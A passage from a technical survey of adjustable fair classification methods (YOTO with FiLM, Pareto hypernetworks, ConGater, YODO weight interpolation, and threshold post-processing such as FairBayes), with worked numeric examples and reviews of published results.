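| | λ = 0.001 | λ = 5 |
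|---|---|---|
| Scales for the two features | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.2 |
| Shifts for the two features | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0.4 |
| Man's features after FiLM | 2.0 and 1.5 | 2.0 and 0.7 |
| Woman's features after FiLM | 2.0 and −0.5 | 2.0 and 0.3 |
| Man's raw output and score | 1.5, score 0.82 | 0.7, score 0.67 |
| Woman's raw output and score | −0.5, score 0.38 | 0.3, score 0.57 |

At the higher setting, the scale of 0.2 shrinks the difference between the two people from 2.0 to 0.4. The shift raises both outputs by 0.4, which puts the woman above the threshold of 0.5. With the scale alone, her raw output would be −0.1 and the model would still refuse her.

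Scales seem to matter more than shifts. *FiLM* (2017), the paper that introduced the method, tested it on answering questions about pictures. Accuracy fell by 1.5% when every scale stayed at 1, and by 0.5% when every shift stayed at 0. This result is relevant to a simpler design, which appends λ to the person's features as an extra column. In the first layer, that column only adds a multiple of λ to each hidden feature, which is a shift without a scale, so any scaling has to come from the later layers.

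FiLM doesn't specify which layers to adjust, and Taufiq and colleagues chose differently for different data. For CelebA, they adjusted the fully connected layers of an image network. Those layers have 64 features each, while each conditioning network has four hidden layers of 256, so the part that processes λ is bigger than the layers it adjusts. For a dataset of 107,106 online comments, they used BERT, a language model that represents each comment as 768 numbers, as the main model. They scaled and shifted all 768 before the last step, so λ can change the importance of each number separately. For Adult and COMPAS, they adjusted only one number, the raw output of a logistic regression.

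### How much capacity the conditional model needs

According to Taufiq and colleagues, Dosovitskiy and Djolonga proved that a conditional model with large enough capacity performs as well as separately trained models. To see why, suppose training draws two values of λ equally often, and the best separate models reach losses of 0.30 at the first and 0.50 at the second. No conditional model can have an average loss below 0.40, and it can reach 0.40 only by matching both separate models. A conditional model flexible enough to match both will therefore do so when its average loss is minimized.

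If the adjustable model is not flexible enough, the guarantee no longer holds, and the average loss does not show which trade-off weights the model handles poorly. An average of 0.42 could mean losses of 0.30 and 0.54 at two weights, or of 0.34 and 0.50. A developer can find out only by training some fixed models for comparison, which YOTO was meant to make unnecessary. Taufiq and colleagues concede that the flexibility assumption may be hard to verify in practice.

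Their design for Adult and COMPAS shows how it can fail. Call the raw output of the logistic regression z. After FiLM it becomes s(λ) × z + m(λ), and the prediction is "yes" when this is above zero. For a positive scale, that is the same as

z > −m(λ) / s(λ)

The right-hand side is the same for everyone, so changing λ only moves a common cut-off up or down a fixed ranking of people. If men rank higher than women throughout, no common cut-off closes the gap unless it accepts nearly everyone or nearly no one. A separately trained logistic regression can change the ranking itself, because a higher λ can reduce the weight of any feature that differs between men and women. Bigger conditioning networks would not help, since they would still return only one scale and one shift.

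The results on Adult are consistent with this limit. Taufiq and colleagues drew a confidence band around the YOTO curve to allow for chance. Before they widened it to allow for a suboptimal YOTO model, 25% of the separately trained models beat the band on demographic parity and 54% on equalized odds. These were the only two of the 12 curves in their main experiment whose bands needed widening. COMPAS had the same design and needed no widening, but with only about 600 people to measure on, its bands are so wide that they could miss a moderate shortfall. On the image and text data, where λ reaches many hidden features, the YOTO curves agreed well with those of separately trained models.

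Experiments outside fairness differ on how much extra capacity is enough. In Dosovitskiy and Djolonga's work on image compression, the conditional model came close to the fixed ones only when its capacity was 33% larger. *Multi-Rate VAE* (Bae, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used much less extra capacity. It studies variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image or text into a short code and then reconstruct it. A weight in the loss balances reconstruction quality against the information in the code. The method scales the hidden features according to this weight, which added at most 5% to the number of parameters in the image experiments. One conditional model matched a curve built from as many as ten separately trained models, and did better on three image datasets.

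Bae and colleagues also prove that, for a simplified autoencoder with only linear layers, scaling alone reproduces the best weights for every value of the loss weight. In that case the capacity assumption holds exactly and with little overhead. The proof depends on the form of the linear autoencoder's solution, and there is no reason to expect it to carry over to a classifier with a fairness penalty. A developer of a fair classifier has no formula for how large the model must be, and the Adult results suggest that the design with the least overhead can be too small.

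### Networks that produce other networks

FiLM adjusts a network's features, whereas a hypernetwork produces all the weights of a second network, called the target network. Navon and colleagues' Pareto hypernetwork takes as input a preference vector r, which contains one positive number for each loss and sums to 1. A preference of (0.8, 0.2) puts four times as much weight on the prediction loss as on the fairness loss.

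In each training step, the hypernetwork receives a random preference and returns weights for the target network. The target network uses these weights to score a batch of people, which gives the losses. The gradient passes back through the weights to the hypernetwork, which is the only network with parameters of its own to train. After training, a user enters a preference once, stores the resulting weights and uses the target network like any fixed model.

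Navon and colleagues draw the preferences from a distribution that favours extremes. With two losses, about two-thirds of the draws would give one of them more than 90% of the weight, so the model trains often near the ends of the frontier. In a test on image data, the choice of distribution had fairly little effect on the results.

There are two versions, and the same preference means something different in each:

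- **Weighted sum.** The hypernetwork minimizes 0.8 × prediction loss + 0.2 × fairness loss. Dividing by 0.8 shows that this is the usual penalty with λ = 0.25.
- **EPO.** The hypernetwork follows the EPO search described earlier, which aims to make 0.8 × prediction loss equal to 0.2 × fairness loss.

The EPO version can reach parts of the frontier that no weighted sum can, but it has to solve a small optimization problem in each step. It also does not minimize any single function, whereas training the weighted-sum version lowers its loss function on average.

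Navon and colleagues give a mathematical reason to think the weighted-sum version can work. Near a well-behaved solution, a small change in the preference causes only a small change in the best network weights, and neural networks can approximate such smooth relationships. The argument holds only locally. In the earlier example with an accurate, a middle and a fair model, the best model switches abruptly from accurate to fair as λ passes 0.5. A hypernetwork's output changes continuously, so around that point it has to produce weights between those of the two models, and the result may do well on neither accuracy nor fairness. Navon and colleagues mention another danger, that the gradients for different preferences can cancel out and stop training even though the target network for each preference could still improve. They still saw good results in their experiments.

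The main drawback of the design is its size. In the fairness experiments, the target network has hidden layers of 40 and 20 features, with 800 weights between them. The hypernetwork computes each of those 800 weights from its own 25 features, which takes 20,000 weights. FiLM would need only a scale and a shift for each of the 60 hidden features, or 120 numbers. For large target networks, the hypernetwork can produce the weights in chunks, reusing the same layers for each chunk. Navon and colleagues did this for an image network with 11.4 million weights.

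### The fairness results for hypernetworks

Navon and colleagues tested their method on three tabular datasets: one of credit card clients who may default, one from a bank's telephone marketing, and Adult. They used one loss for prediction and one each for differences in false positive and false negative rates, the two differences that equalized odds rules out. Each comparison method trained a separate fixed model for each of ten preferences. They measured hypervolume, here a three-dimensional volume, from the losses with a reference point of (1, 1, 1).

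| Method | Preferences evaluated | Adult | Default | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed models, weighted sum | 10 | 0.628 | 0.522 | 0.704 |
| Fixed models, EPO | 10 | 0.608 | 0.537 | 0.713 |
| Hypernetwork, weighted sum | 150 | 0.658 | 0.551 | 0.730 |
| Hypernetwork, weighted sum | the same 10 | 0.624 | 0.538 | 0.695 |
| Hypernetwork, EPO | 150 | 0.648 | 0.548 | 0.748 |
| Hypernetwork, EPO | the same 10 | 0.631 | 0.531 | 0.717 |

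The headline result is the hypernetwork's hypervolume of 0.658 on Adult, against 0.628 for the fixed weighted-sum models. But that comparison used 150 hypernetwork models and only ten fixed ones, and adding models to a set can never reduce its hypervolume. On the same ten preferences, the weighted-sum hypernetwork was slightly worse than the fixed weighted-sum models on Adult and Bank and better on Default. The EPO hypernetwork was better than the fixed EPO models on Adult and Bank and slightly worse on Default. Most of these differences are small, and the published figures include no spread across repeated training runs. The results suggest that one training run gave models about as good as those from ten separate runs.

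The 150 preferences still help someone who wants a compromise between two of the ten. Choosing at random between neighbouring fixed models would also provide such compromises, but Navon and colleagues did not include that baseline. They also calculated their hypervolumes from losses, which do not measure the gaps in actual decisions.

Users also need the model to deliver the compromise they asked for. Navon and colleagues measure this with uniformity, which is 1 when the weighted losses are equal, the condition EPO is designed to reach. Suppose the preference is (0.8, 0.2) and the losses are 0.3 and 0.4. The weighted losses are 0.24 and 0.08, which are 75% and 25% of their sum, and the uniformity is 0.87. With losses of 0.2 and 0.8, both weighted losses would be 0.16 and the uniformity would be 1.

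On this measure, fixed EPO models had the best published scores on all three datasets. On Adult they scored 0.734, against 0.701 for the EPO hypernetwork and 0.289 for the weighted-sum hypernetwork. The choice of preferences matters here too. On the same ten preferences as the fixed models, the EPO hypernetwork scored 0.742 on Adult, but it remained behind on Default (0.395 against 0.533) and Bank (0.833 against 0.881). The low scores for weighted sums are expected, because a weighted sum is not designed to equalize the weighted losses.

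### Later designs

*Improving Pareto Front Learning via Multi-Sample Hypernetworks* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2022) improves the training of the 2020 Pareto hypernetwork, which handles one preference at a time and does not account for how the resulting models relate to each other. The newer method draws several preferences in each step, produces a target network for each, and adjusts the hypernetwork to increase the hypervolume that the target networks cover together. This favors models that are spread out, because a model nearly identical to another adds little hypervolume. A second term keeps each model close to the preference that produced it.

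Hoang and colleagues evaluated every method on the same preferences, which avoids comparing 150 models with ten. Their version had a higher hypervolume than both original versions on all six datasets. On images of two handwritten digits, its hypervolume was 3.012, compared with 2.868 for the EPO version and 2.859 for the weighted-sum version. None of the six is a fairness dataset, so the size of the improvement for fair classifiers is unknown. They also confirmed the weakness of weighted sums on an artificial problem with a non-convex frontier, where nearly all of the weighted-sum hypernetwork's solutions clustered at the two ends of the frontier.

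Their comparison includes COSMOS, a 2021 method that drops the hypernetwork and feeds the preference into a single network together with the data. COSMOS beat both original hypernetworks on the three image datasets, by 0.02 to 0.09 in hypervolume, but did worse on a regression dataset with seven tasks, scoring 0.830 against their 0.932 and 0.934. So adding the preference as an input can be enough, at least with two losses. Hoang and colleagues object that it is unclear how to attach a preference to arbitrary kinds of data, but in a table the preference is the extra column described above.

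ConGater, which Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues published in 2024, makes a language model adjustable by adding small modules called gate adapters. A gate can weaken a hidden feature by multiplying it by a number below 1. The user can choose any setting from one where the gates leave the model unchanged to one where they remove as much information about the sensitive attribute as they were trained to remove.

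Masoudian and colleagues trained the gates against an adversary on three classification tasks with four sensitive attributes. ConGater kept higher task performance than comparable methods, and its hidden features contained less information about the attributes. In a separate test on search results, the fully debiased version was as fair as strong recent methods and had more than twice their task performance. The classification results measure information in the features rather than gaps in decisions. Features with no information about a person's group would guarantee a demographic parity gap of zero, but a developer cannot tell from a partial reduction how large the remaining gap is.

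### From a setting to a gap

A user who raises λ expects the gap to shrink. For models that minimize the loss exactly, the soft gap at least never grows. Take two settings, λ₁ and a larger λ₂, and let C and F stand for the prediction loss and the fairness loss of the best model at each. Since each model is the best at its own setting,

C₁ + λ₁F₁ ≤ C₂ + λ₁F₂

C₂ + λ₂F₂ ≤ C₁ + λ₂F₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling the prediction losses leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(F₂ − F₁) ≤ 0, so F₂ cannot be larger than F₁.

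A conditional model offers no such guarantee, because it only approximates the best model at each setting. The derivation also covers only the penalty used in training. Taufiq and colleagues penalize the soft gap in their YOTO models, but the hard gap can rise while the soft gap falls. As with a fixed model, one cannot tell from λ in advance how large the gap will be. The practical solution is to run the finished model at many settings on held-out data, record the accuracy and hard gap at each, and choose a setting from the results. This requires only predictions, with no further training.

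The list can include settings that did not come up in training. Navon and colleagues trained a hypernetwork on a fixed grid of preferences for the seven-task regression dataset, then tested it on preferences as far from the grid as possible. Hypervolume went from 0.7337 to 0.7336, and uniformity from 0.163 to 0.158. The experiment covered only preferences between the training points. The training loss does not control how a model trained on λ values up to 10 behaves at a λ of 50.

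Developers therefore have to choose the range in advance, although the exact limits may not matter much. Bae and colleagues varied the lower limit of their loss weight between 0.001 and 1, and the upper limit between 0.1 and 10. Wider ranges gave longer trade-off curves, but the area under the curve stayed about the same. In their setting, widening the range added trade-offs without noticeably worsening the ones the model already covered.

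## Adjustable models built on a line between two sets of weights

Conditional networks such as YOTO need extra layers to turn the trade-off weight into scales and shifts. You Only Debias Once (YODO), which Han and colleagues presented at the 2025 Conference on Parsimony and Learning, has no such layers. It stores two complete sets of weights for the same network, ω₁ for accuracy and ω₂ for fairness, and the user picks a position α between them. The network then runs with the weights

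θ = (1 − α)ω₁ + αω₂

A weight that is 2.0 in ω₁ and 1.0 in ω₂ becomes 1.7 at α = 0.3. The mixed weights form an ordinary network of the original size, so a user who keeps one setting can compute them once and then score people as with any fixed model.

### Training both ends at once

YODO trains ω₁ and ω₂ together. For each batch of people, the training procedure:

1. draws α uniformly between 0 and 1;
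2. mixes the two sets of weights and scores the batch with the resulting network;
3. computes the loss L_ce + α × λ_max × L_fair + β × cos²(ω₁, ω₂);
4. updates both ω₁ and ω₂.

L_fair is the soft gap, and λ_max is the trade-off weight at the fairness end of the line. The last term keeps the two sets of weights dissimilar. The prediction loss counts fully at every position on the line, because a network trained on the soft gap alone could close the gap by giving everyone the same score.

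Let g be the gradient of L_ce + αλ_max L_fair with respect to the mixed weights θ. Raising a weight in ω₁ by one unit raises the mixed weight by 1 − α, and raising it in ω₂ raises the mixed weight by α. By the chain rule,

gradient for ω₁ = (1 − α) × g

gradient for ω₂ = α × g

One calculation of g is therefore enough for both ends. Han and colleagues use the extreme cases to explain why the ends specialise. Training changes only ω₁ at α = 0, using the prediction loss alone, and only ω₂ at α = 1, with the fairness penalty at full strength.

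A uniform draw of α almost never lands exactly on 0 or 1, however, so nearly every batch updates both ends with a mixed loss. The ends differ only in their average updates over many batches. Both 1 − α and α average 1/2, so the prediction loss has the same average weight in the updates to each end. The gradient of L_fair is multiplied by λ_max × α(1 − α) for ω₁ and by λ_max × α² for ω₂. These factors average λ_max/6 and λ_max/3, so the fairness loss affects ω₂ twice as strongly as ω₁, as long as the gradients are similar all along the line. Once the ends have moved apart, the gradients also differ between positions.

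### A scorer with two weights

Suppose a lender's model computes a raw output by adding a person's qualifications and a proxy for sex, such as working hours, each multiplied by a weight. In this invented example, the proxy is 1 for men and −1 for women. The most accurate model gives both features a weight of 1, and the fairest gives the proxy a weight of 0. So ω₁ is (1, 1), ω₂ is (1, 0), and the mixed weights are (1, 1 − α). A man and a woman who both have qualifications of 0.4 get these results:

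| α | Weight on the proxy | Man's raw output and score | Woman's raw output and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.4, score 0.80 | −0.6, score 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9, score 0.71 | −0.1, score 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.65, score 0.66 | 0.15, score 0.54 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4, score 0.60 | 0.4, score 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model accepts the man throughout and the woman once α is above 0.6.

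A simplified loss shows how training could find these ends. Let w be the weight on the proxy, and suppose the prediction loss is (w − 1)²/2, the fairness loss is |w|, and λ_max is 1. For positive w, the gradient is w − 1 + α. Both ends start at 0.5. A batch with α = 0.25 has a gradient of −0.25, so training raises w, and three-quarters of that change goes to ω₁. A batch with α = 0.75 has a gradient of +0.25, so training lowers w, and three-quarters of that change goes to ω₂. After both batches, ω₁ has risen and ω₂ has fallen. Training settles when the gradient is zero at every position, which requires w = 1 − α, the line from ω₁ = 1 to ω₂ = 0.

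The straight line fits perfectly here because the best weight happens to change at a constant rate. With λ_max = 2, the best w is 1 − 2α until it reaches 0 at α = 0.5 and then stays at 0, which no straight line can match. The line with the lowest average loss runs from about 0.54 to −0.04, so even at α = 0 the model gives the proxy only about half the weight that the most accurate model would. In this example, a higher λ_max lowers accuracy even for users who ask for no fairness.

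### Why averaging two trained networks fails

With a linear scorer, a developer could also train an accurate model and a fair model separately and mix their weights afterwards, because this just mixes their raw outputs. Mixing weights doesn't have this effect when the network has hidden layers.

A small network with two hidden units approves a loan if income exceeds debt by more than 1. The first unit computes max(0, income), the second computes max(0, debt), and the raw output is first − second − 1. If we swap the two units and their output weights, the first computes max(0, debt), the second computes max(0, income), and the raw output becomes −first + second − 1. The network still makes exactly the same decisions.

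Halfway between the two versions, each hidden unit computes max(0, (income + debt)/2). Each output weight is the average of 1 and −1, which is 0. The raw output is −1 for everyone, so the averaged network refuses every applicant. At other positions, for positive incomes and debts, it is

(1 − 2α)² × (income − debt) − 1

An applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 1 has a raw output of 1 at both ends of the line, but at α = 0.25 the output is −0.5, which is a refusal.

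Any hidden layer allows such swaps. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of equivalent arrangements at 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a three-layer network with 512 units per layer. Even a single layer of 256 units has about 10⁵⁰⁷ possible orders, and nothing makes two training runs with different random starts end up with the same one.

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) measures the damage by the error barrier, the largest rise in error on the straight line between two networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and Denton, 2024) reports that the line between two reordered versions of one trained network tends to cross a high loss barrier, as in the loan example. *Learning Neural Network Subspaces* (Wortsman, Horton and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that averaging the weights of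 two separately trained networks produces a network no more accurate than an untrained one.

Ainsworth and colleagues removed the barrier between two separately trained networks, on a standard set of small images, by reordering the units of one network to match the other before averaging. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) found that, on pictures of clothing, reordering eliminated the barrier only when the networks were wide enough. Extreme width may make reordering unnecessary. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), Ito, Yamada and colleagues averaged networks 16 to 32 times their usual width without reordering them, and lost only 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points of accuracy.

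Han and colleagues tested the naive approach by training an accurate network and a fair one separately and mixing their weights. The error rate was relatively high at α = 0.5. (They write that mixing "achieves no worse accuracy", which seems to be a slip for "no better".) This result supports training the two ends together, but it does not rule out improved versions of averaging. Wortsman and colleagues note that mixing weights along a straight line does work when the networks share the first part of their training. The network that Han and colleagues used for photographs had already been trained on ImageNet, a large image collection. A developer could fine-tune that network twice, with and without a fairness penalty, and average the resulting weights, which would be a stronger baseline than averaging two networks with unrelated starts.

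### Where the line comes from

Wortsman and colleagues introduced the training procedure that YODO adapts, but they trained every position on the line for accuracy alone. They wanted models that were equally good but made different mistakes, so that combining the predictions of two of them would be more accurate than using one. On image classification, networks over a large part of the line were at least as accurate as ordinarily trained ones, especially near the middle. One of the networks trained on ImageNet was slightly less accurate than its ordinarily trained counterpart after 100 passes through the data and needed longer training to surpass it.

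The dissimilarity term comes from the same work. It is the squared cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, which is smallest when they are at right angles. Wortsman and colleagues needed it because both ends had the same objective, and combining their predictions brought little benefit without it. YODO's ends already have different objectives, so the case for the term is weaker. It can also conflict with the rest of the loss. In the two-weight scorer, the line from (1, 1) to (1, 0) minimises the other losses, but its ends are 45 degrees apart, with a squared cosine of 0.5, so the term would push them away from that line. The conflict is probably milder in a large network, which has many equally good sets of weights. Han and colleagues did not vary the term's strength, β, in any experiment, so its contribution is unknown.

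A closer precedent is *Pareto Manifold Learning*, in which Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret (2022) gave each of several tasks its own set of weights and, as in YODO, used the same random number to mix the weights and to balance the losses. They describe this as a special case of a hypernetwork, one that mixes stored weights instead of generating new ones. They also proved that keeping to a straight line need not limit what the model can represent. For any finite list of continuous functions and any desired precision, some network has two sets of weights such that the line between them includes an approximation of each function. The theorem does not establish how large that network must be, whether training will find it, or whether the functions will appear in a useful order.

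The order of the models along the line matters because a user who raises α expects the gap to shrink. Dimitriadis and colleagues tried several positions on the line per batch and penalised the network whenever a model nearer to one task's end did worse on that task than a model farther away. They chose the strength of this penalty by hypervolume. The penalty improved results on census data, where the tasks were to predict age and education level, but on images of digits the best strength was zero. In their comparisons, results followed the preference more reliably with the line than with hypernetworks or COSMOS, which feeds the preference in with the data. YODO does not penalise the wrong order, so, as with YOTO, a higher setting does not guarantee a smaller gap.

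Batch normalization layers rescale hidden features using running averages of their mean and variance, and the right averages depend on the network's weights. Wortsman and colleagues recomputed these averages with a pass through the training data for every position they tested on the line. Han and colleagues' prediction procedure consists only of choosing α, mixing the weights and computing the output. ResNet-18, the image network in the YODO experiments, normally contains batch normalization layers, so without the extra pass, a network at α = 0 could be using averages collected from positions all along the line.

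### The experiments on tables and photographs

Han and colleagues used the CelebA photographs and four sources of tabular data, two of them in both one-year and five-year versions. For the tabular data, they used a two-layer network with 256 hidden units.

| Dataset | Records | Sensitive attributes | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Sex, race | 2 |
| KDD Census | 299,285 | Sex, race | 2 |
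| ACS Income, one year | 265,171 | Sex, race | 8 |
| ACS Income, five years | 1,315,945 | Sex, race | 8 |
| ACS Employment, one year | 136,965 | Sex | 8 |
| ACS Employment, five years | 665,137 | Sex | 8 |
| CelebA | 202,599 | Sex, age | 30 |

YODO trained on Adult for only two passes. With 512 people per batch, that is fewer than 200 batches, so it learned the whole line from fewer than 200 draws of α.

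Each experiment compared one YODO model, evaluated at many positions along the line, with the 20 fixed models described earlier. With λ_max set to 1, both approaches covered the same range of trade-off weights. The other baselines were the prejudice remover, adversarial debiasing and a network trained without a fairness penalty.

The YODO curve coincided with that of the fixed models in most plots. On Adult, KDD Census and CelebA, some positions on the line had a lower error and a smaller gap than the network trained without a penalty. Han and colleagues attribute this to YODO learning a whole line of models instead of a single point. That is plausible, since Wortsman and colleagues also found that training a line can improve accuracy, but a small advantage over one network could also be due to chance.

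YODO did about as well when Han and colleagues replaced the penalty with one for equal opportunity or equalized odds. The equalized odds penalty is the sum of two soft gaps, one among people with positive labels and one among people with negative labels. Han and colleagues also applied YODO to Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity. A small network with two sets of weights classified each comment from its BERT representation. Here too, raising α gradually increased the error rate and reduced the gap.

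The training penalty covers only the soft gap, so it matters how the scores change along the line. On ACS Income and CelebA, the full distributions of men's and women's scores became more alike as α rose. This is better evidence than a small difference in averages, because identical distributions make the hard gap zero at every threshold, but it is limited to plots for two datasets. When the CelebA task was to predict whether someone is labelled attractive, a higher α lowered women's scores and raised men's, and both averages moved toward 0.5. Many people may therefore end up close to the threshold, where a small change in score reverses the decision.

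### Smoothness and chance

Han and colleagues found that YODO's curve was often smoother than the fixed models' curve, most visibly on CelebA, and took this as a sign of stability and robustness. A smooth curve makes it easier to choose a setting, but some of the smoothness follows from the design. Moving α from 0.50 to 0.51 changes each weight by 1% of the difference between the two ends, so most people's scores hardly change. Two fixed models with neighbouring values of λ come from separate training runs, and random variation between runs makes their curve jagged. YODO's training also varies from run to run, but this can shift the whole curve without making it less smooth.

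Network size also affects smoothness. Han and colleagues ran YODO on CelebA with six image networks of increasing size, and the trade-off was adjustable in all of them. It fluctuated more in the two smallest, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, than in the four larger ones. The main CelebA results come from ResNet-18, so YODO can produce smoother trade-offs than those results show. This pattern fits Ito and colleagues' finding that wide networks are easier to average, although the six networks differ in depth as well as width.

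The claim that YODO matches fixed training rests on plotted curves. Han and colleagues give no spread across repeated runs for accuracy or for the gap. They averaged ten runs only for training time, which was about a third longer than for one fixed model. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted three separate runs of their line on census data, and all three produced a wide range of good compromises. This makes it less likely that YODO's results depend on a lucky start, but their tasks did not involve fairness. Sakata and Fukuchi compared five methods for fair classification, including YOTO but not YODO. It is fair to conclude that one YODO model gives roughly the same compromises as 20 fixed models on these datasets, but the published results are not enough to tell whether either approach is better by a fraction of a point.

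### Choosing the far end of the line

The highest setting, α = 1, corresponds to a fixed model with λ = λ_max, so λ_max limits how fair the model can become. In the earlier example, where the best gap is √(0.001/λ), the smallest possible gap is 3.2 points with a λ_max of 1 and 1.4 points with a λ_max of 5. A user who later needs a gap below this minimum has to train again.

Setting λ_max very high as a precaution can reduce accuracy. On ACS Income, Han and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5 and got the best results at 1. At 5, the error rate was higher than the highest error rate of the model with λ_max = 1. If this is true for every α, users cannot recover the lost accuracy by choosing α = 0. One possible reason, based on the two-weight scorer, is that a straight line fits the best weights less well as the range grows. Uniform sampling also contributes, because with λ_max = 5 only one batch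 in five has a trade-off weight below 1.

Han and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how λ_max affects the range of gaps, writing in one place that λ_max = 1 gave the largest range and in another that the range expands as λ_max increases. The best value also depends on the data, since YODO did best on the Jigsaw comments with λ_max at 2 or more. A developer with a new dataset may therefore need several training runs to find a good value. Han and colleagues used nine, trying values from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.5.

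## Adjusting a trained model by moving its decision thresholds

YOTO and YODO change people's scores when the user changes the setting. Post-processing, which is several years older, leaves the scores alone and changes the thresholds that turn them into decisions. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) showed how to derive a fairer classifier from any trained model. The developer needs a sample of scores, groups and true labels to build the classifier, but only a person's score and group to apply it. A lender could therefore use this method on credit scores it buys from another company, without seeing the model or the features behind them.

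Hardt and colleagues required exactly equal error rates between groups, so their method produced one fair classifier for each model. Letting the user choose how large a gap to allow makes the method adjustable, because changing the allowed gap requires only new thresholds.

### The optimal thresholds for demographic parity

Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, derived the most accurate rule for any tolerance. Write η for a person's true probability of a positive label, and p_a for the share of the population that belongs to group a. The rule accepts a person in group a when

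η > 1/2 + (2a − 1)t / (2p_a)

The number t is the same for everyone. The factor 2a − 1 is +1 for group 1 and −1 for group 0, so the two thresholds move in opposite directions. With groups of equal size and t = 0.1, the thresholds are 0.6 for group 1 and 0.4 for group 0. If group 0 starts with the higher acceptance rate, t is negative.

Like the reductions approach of Agarwal and colleagues, the rule penalizes the gap. Here t is the accuracy that the user will give up for each unit of reduction in the gap. Among n people, accepting one person instead of refusing them changes expected accuracy by (2η − 1)/n and raises their group's acceptance rate by 1/(n × p_a). For group 1, this widens the gap, so acceptance is worthwhile only if 2η − 1 is greater than t/p₁, which is the formula above. For group 0, acceptance narrows the gap, so the sign of the t term flips. In effect, t is a trade-off weight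 λ applied directly to accuracy and the hard gap rather than to smooth substitutes.

Dividing by p_a moves the smaller group's threshold further. Changing one decision alters a small group's acceptance rate more than a large group's, so it improves parity more for the same loss of accuracy. With the shares of men and women in Adult, t = 0.1 gives thresholds of 0.574 for men, the larger group, and 0.347 for women.

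Suppose two groups have ten people each, with these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

- Group 1: 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.65, 0.57, 0.53, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20
- Group 0: 0.85, 0.75, 0.60, 0.46, 0.42, 0.30, 0.25, 0.17, 0.12, 0.08

| | t = 0 | t = 0.05 | t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for groups 1 and 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.60 and 0.40 |
| People accepted in group 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
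| People accepted in group 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Demographic parity gap | 40 points | 20 points | 0 |
| Expected accuracy | 73.0% | 72.3% | 70.8% |

Going from t = 0 to t = 0.05 reverses the decisions for the people at 0.53 and 0.46. Reversing these two decisions loses the least accuracy, with expected losses of 0.06 and 0.08 correct decisions. The next step reverses the decisions at 0.57 and 0.42, which have larger expected losses. Moving both thresholds matters because a developer who kept group 1's threshold at 0.5 and lowered only group 0's would have to accept everyone in group 0 down to 0.25, and accuracy would fall to 67.3%.

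Closing the first 20 points of the gap lowers accuracy by 0.7 points, and closing the next 20 lowers it by 1.5 points. Because the rule always starts with the decisions that lose the least accuracy for each point of gap closed, the frontier is convex when the probabilities are known, and raising t does not skip compromises the way a weighted sum can skip fixed models. However, if many people have exactly the same probability, moving a threshold past them changes all their decisions at once, and Zeng and colleagues' rule has to randomize among them to reach a gap in between.

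### From a tolerance to a value of t

Users are more likely to know what gap they can accept than what t should be. Zeng and colleagues turn one into the other with an algorithm called FairBayes. It begins by training an ordinary model, without a fairness penalty, to estimate η from the features and the group. Given a tolerance δ, it then works only with the stored scores:

1. Compute the gap at t = 0. If it is at most δ, keep both thresholds at 0.5.
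2. Otherwise, try a value of t in the middle of the possible range and count how many people each group's threshold accepts.
3. If the gap is still too large, continue in the upper half of the range. If it is at or below δ, or has changed sign, continue in the lower half.
4. Repeat until the range is negligibly small.

This binary search works because raising t can only lower group 1's acceptance rate and raise group 0's, so the signed gap never increases. For the 20 people above and a tolerance of 20 points, the search could start at t = 0.25, where the gap is 30 points in group 0's favour. It then tries 0.125 (no gap), 0.0625 (20 points in group 1's favour) and 0.03125 (30 points in group 1's favour), and converges on a value just above 0.04. Sakata and Fukuchi point out that the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. Every round reuses the same scores.

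FairBayes lets the user set the permitted hard gap directly, whereas with a fixed model or YOTO the user picks a weight and then measures the gap. But the FairBayes search guarantees the permitted gap only on the data used to choose the thresholds, and the gap among new people will vary around it.

A different fairness measure requires a different formula but no new training. For equal opportunity, the threshold is

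s_a / (2s_a − (2a − 1)t)

where s_a is the share of the whole population that belongs to group a and has a positive label. The two measures can call for quite different thresholds. Among the 20 people above, a common threshold of 0.5 accepts an expected 85% of the qualified people in group 1 and 55% of those in group 0. The thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4, which close the parity gap, accept 67% and 77%, so they overshoot equal opportunity by 10 points.

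Moving thresholds has no effect where people use the scores directly, for example when doctors see patients in order of risk. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *FairPOT*, adjust the scores in such cases. They shift an adjustable top fraction of the disadvantaged group's scores toward the other group's distribution and leave all other scores unchanged. They measure how well the scores rank people across groups instead of comparing acceptance rates.

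### Why thresholds might be enough

If the best classifier always consists of one threshold per group, it is unclear what a fairness penalty, a conditional network or a line in weight space could add. The argument for demographic parity has five steps:

1. How likely a decision is to be correct depends only on the decision and on the person's η. Two applicants with η = 0.7 are interchangeable as far as accuracy is concerned, whatever their other features.
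2. The parity gap depends only on how many people the classifier accepts in each group.
3. Suppose a classifier accepts someone with η = 0.5 and refuses someone in the same group with η = 0.7. Swapping the two decisions leaves the gap unchanged and adds 0.4 expected correct decisions. The best classifier leaves no such swap to make, so it accepts each group from the top down to some threshold.
4. The frontier therefore consists of pairs of thresholds, and no training method that uses the same features can get beyond it.
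5. Ordinary training already aims at η, because cross-entropy is lowest when the scores equal the true probabilities. A developer can therefore train for accuracy alone and choose the thresholds afterwards.

The first four steps are mathematical. Wilms and Heitz proved the result in May 2026 for a wide class of fairness measures and for every tolerance. Their proof uses the same kind of swap to show that any other rule can be improved. Earlier theorems covered particular measures and mostly required full equality.

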